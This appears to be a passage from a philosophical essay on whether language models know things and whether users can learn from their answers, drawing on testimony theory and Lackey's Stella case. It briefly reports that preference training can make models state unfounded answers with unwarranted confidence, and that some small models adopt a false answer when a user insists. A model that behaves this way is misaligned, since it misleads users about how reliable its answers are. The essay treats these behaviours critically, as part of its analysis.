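The first step in their argument also seems too generous. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct answers to a wide range of arithmetic questions, yet few people would say that it knows any arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a calculator doesn't understand the questions. But Goddu and colleagues dispute that ChatGPT understands them either, so the argument can't take this for granted. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises a related objection, that Cappelen and Dever don't explore what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could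 be if it has them. Still, a current model can state what follows from "Elizabeth died in 1603" and what would count against it, which neither a calculator nor Brandom's parrot can do.

Other positions are more moderate. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats knowledge, beliefs and desires as less demanding to attribute to language models than consciousness, and urges more caution about the latter. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it, which is roughly an internal structure that causes and explains what a system can do, whether or not the system could put it into words. Tacit knowledge would distinguish a model from a list of answers, but people who ask whether someone knows a date are usually asking about something else.

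### Judging the answer without a knower

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) thinks that language models have no beliefs or intentions and don't know things as people do, but that we can still judge their answers as claims to knowledge. If a model with no access to shipping records says that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday, we can call that assertion unjustified without deciding whether the model has a mind.

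This approach is practical because we can often find out what evidence a system had. DeVilling asks whether the force of an answer matches that evidence, and Bronder's program similarly checked whether a table supported a model's answer. That check did not require assuming that the model believed anything.

Calibration scores don't measure whether a model's wording matches its confidence. In one of DeVilling's examples, a model is 70 percent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 of them right, so its calibration is perfect. But it states every answer without qualification, and users who take these statements at face value will be wrong 30 percent of the time. DeVilling wants the wording to show the model's doubt.

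He blames the flat statements on a training method in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Raters tend to prefer confident, complete answers, so a model can learn to sound knowledgeable even when it has no basis for its answer. That is plausible where raters can't check the facts. But he goes too far when he says truth has no influence on this training, because raters sometimes notice mistakes. Developers can also reward right answers directly, as He et al. did when they trained a model to decline to answer.

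The approach also leaves a gap in responsibility. If there is no knower behind a system's answer, someone else has to be responsible for it, and the obvious candidate is the company that offers the answers to the public.

### Platypuses and professors

An early attempt to settle the question by definition shows how much depends on the definition. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models:

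- **True belief**, after Sartwell. The proposition is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that conflicts with it.
- **Justified true belief**. The proposition is true, the model is confident of it, and there is a rationale for it.
- **Knowledge as basic**, after Williamson. The proposition is in the model's "knowledge bank".
- **Virtue**, after Zagzebski. The proposition is true, and the model believes it only because it is aiming at the truth.
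- **Prediction**, after the British philosopher J. L. Austin. The model probably has true beliefs about the proposition and about the relevant things that follow from it.

Fierro and colleagues tested some of these definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model didn't know they were, on the first definition. When asked to explain step by step, the model listed the features that make platypuses mammals and noted that they lack some typical ones, so it passed the second definition. It also passed the last definition, because it is mostly true that mammals don't lay eggs.

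The contradiction may not be real. A biologist might also answer no if asked whether mammals lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. People likewise say that dogs have four legs without denying that some have three. The first definition is also far too demanding. In standard logic, every logical truth follows from any proposition, so under this definition nobody could know that platypuses are mammals without believing every logical truth.

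The version of Williamson's view has the opposite fault, because it doesn't require truth. A model with the false sentence "Elizabeth died in 1558" in its knowledge bank would count as knowing it, although Williamson holds that nobody can know a falsehood.

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The rest of each group gave other answers or were undecided.

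| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they, in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

There were only about 38 computer scientists, so the difference between their 34 and 31 percent is about one person. The gap between the two professions is larger, and Fierro and colleagues think this is partly because philosophers and computer scientists define knowledge differently. About half of the philosophers disagreed that knowledge is true belief, while about half of the computer scientists agreed. But majorities of both groups favoured the virtue account, so definitions can't explain the whole gap. Few respondents in either group said that no non-human could know something, although the question didn't rule out animals.

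These answers date from 2024 and concern much weaker models. A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), asked researchers about intelligence rather than knowledge. About 71 percent didn't consider the language-model systems of the time intelligent. Senior researchers were the most sceptical, at 77 percent, while 56 percent of students thought the systems were intelligent. In a ranking by how many researchers considered each entity intelligent, the systems came between ants and amoebas. But something can know a little without being very intelligent, as a dog knows where its bowl is, so these results don't show how researchers would now answer the question about knowledge.

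### Testimony or a reading

Most people who ask a system when Elizabeth died want to know the date themselves and don't care whether the system knows it. They might learn it by testimony, as you would if Priya told you it was 1603, or from an instrument, as you learn the temperature from a thermometer. You can ask Priya how she knows and blame her if she was careless. You can't blame a thermometer, but you can test it, and if it was accurate this morning, it will probably be accurate this afternoon.

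People often treat a system's answers like Priya's. As Petruzella (2026) points out, they challenge the answers, correct them and cite them as sources. He uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between an informant and a mere source. A man who tells you that it is raining is an informant, but if you just notice his wet coat, he is a mere source. People cite almanacs too, so how they treat a language model's answers doesn't settle whether it is an informant or a mere source.

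Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that accepted theories of testimony commonly rule out machines as informants. His earlier article, *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023), rejects both "testimony-based" and "instrument-based" as descriptions of what people learn from conversational AI, and discusses a category of "technology-based" beliefs. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, expresses doubt about revising existing concepts or inventing new ones. It describes present-day systems as unlikely to have the communicative intentions that testimony usually requires.

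In another thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, DuVall (2026) concludes that a language model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances but not a credible testifier of the standard kind. This combination sounds odd, because we normally rely on experts by taking their word. It makes more sense if a good record is enough to make something an expert on a subject, while giving one's word takes something more.

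Ted Mark proposes a different reading in a conference abstract published by UC Irvine (2026), treating a model's outputs as indirect reports of what some speaker would say. On this view, "1603" means something like "A historian would say that it was 1603." If the report is reliable, the user can believe the date on the historian's authority. This reading suits questions that experts have already answered better than it suits new results. In some of the problems in *TheoPhysEval*, GPT-6 Astra was right and the experts' own solutions were wrong, so faithfully reporting what those experts would have said would have given a wrong answer.

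For most users, a language model has the drawbacks of both. It answers in words, as Priya does, but its confident tone doesn't show that anyone is sure. Like a thermometer, it needs testing, but accurate answers about monarchs don't show that it will be accurate about obscure people.

### The teacher who didn't believe it

If models don't know anything, it may seem that nobody can learn anything from what they tell us. Many philosophers have accepted a principle that would have this result:

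A hearer knows that *p* from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows that *p*.

On one view of testimony, a speaker can't pass on knowledge she doesn't have. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* discusses a famous counterexample by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Stella is a devout schoolteacher who believes in creationism and rejects evolution. She admits that her belief rests on faith and that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to know it, although Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

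Stella's case differs from that of Ian, an eight-year-old who phones an internet company for his father, who has lost his voice. Ian repeats the instructions without understanding them, and his father repairs the connection. A defender of the principle can say that Ian only relayed someone else's words, like an answering machine, but can't say the same of Stella, because she understands the lesson and presents it as an expert.

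Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words, not from the speaker's beliefs, according to *Learning from Words*, a review of her book in Philosophy Now. In another review, also titled *Learning from Words*, Zimmerman (2008) thinks she succeeds in showing that people can come to know things from speakers who don't believe what they say. The words must be reliable, safe and sensitive, and the hearer must not be in a Gettier case. None of these conditions requires the speaker to have a mind. So if a system's answer meets them, a user can learn from it that Elizabeth died in 1603, even if Goddu and colleagues are right that the system knows nothing.

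Paul Faulkner replies that the children know only because someone further back, such as a biologist, knew. This weaker principle still allows us to learn the date of Elizabeth's death from a system, because historians knew it and their books were in the training text. The principle would be a problem for new results, which nobody knew before the system produced them. Carter and Nickel challenge the principle with an imagined case of three religious physicists whose faith implies that a certain particle doesn't exist. One of them detects it anyway, the other two replicate the result, and a leading journal publishes it. Stella teaches the result to her physics class. The pupils seem to know that the particle exists, although nobody before them in the chain believed it.

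The example works only if knowledge requires belief. Radford or Tebben could say that the physicists know the particle exists, since they established it properly and stand behind the published result. Anyone who accepts that must give up the counterexample, but then can't deny that a machine knows just because it lacks belief. Anyone who still thinks knowledge requires belief should accept that it can come from a chain without a knower. So on either view, a model's lack of belief doesn't prevent its users from knowing a new result.

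Robert Audi raises a harder objection. If Stella would teach whatever the school required, her words could easily have been false, and children who rely only on her word don't gain knowledge. If they also have reason to think the school teaches only truths, they may gain knowledge, but not purely by testimony. Small language models can be like this version of Stella. Several that Dutta and colleagues tested usually adopted a false answer when the user insisted on it. A user who insists on 1603 until such a model agrees has learned nothing, even though 1603 is right, because the model might have agreed just as readily to 1601.

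The second half of Audi's objection is less worrying for users. Someone who trusts a system because of its test results may not know the date purely by testimony, but they can still know it, just as people can know the temperature from a thermometer that someone has tested.

### What the user has to check

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* discusses whether a hearer needs grounds for thinking a source is reliable, or whether the source only has to be reliable. If reliability is enough, a user who believes everything a reliable system says can know a great deal without checking any of it. But a user who has no idea whether the system is reliable resembles Norman, who trusted his clairvoyance without having a reason to.

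The stricter answer seems better for language models, because their reliability varies so much and their tone doesn't show when they are reliable. It need not be burdensome, since someone who has often seen a system get well-known dates right has a fair reason to accept 1603. That experience is a poor reason to accept a deadline for filing a legal claim, so in that case the user should find out what the answer is based on.

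Asking the system whether it is sure adds little, since it may justify any answer or change its answer when questioned. Asking a second system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's sources and mistakes. Reading the cited record to check that it supports the answer is usually better.

Suppose a user asks a system when Elizabeth I died. She has good reason to trust its dates, but this time it reached the correct answer, 1603, by adding fifty years to 1553. If she accepts the answer on trust, her belief is true and justified, but she is right only by luck, like Smith with his ten coins. If she then confirms the date in a reliable record and relies on that instead, she knows it, even though the system did not.
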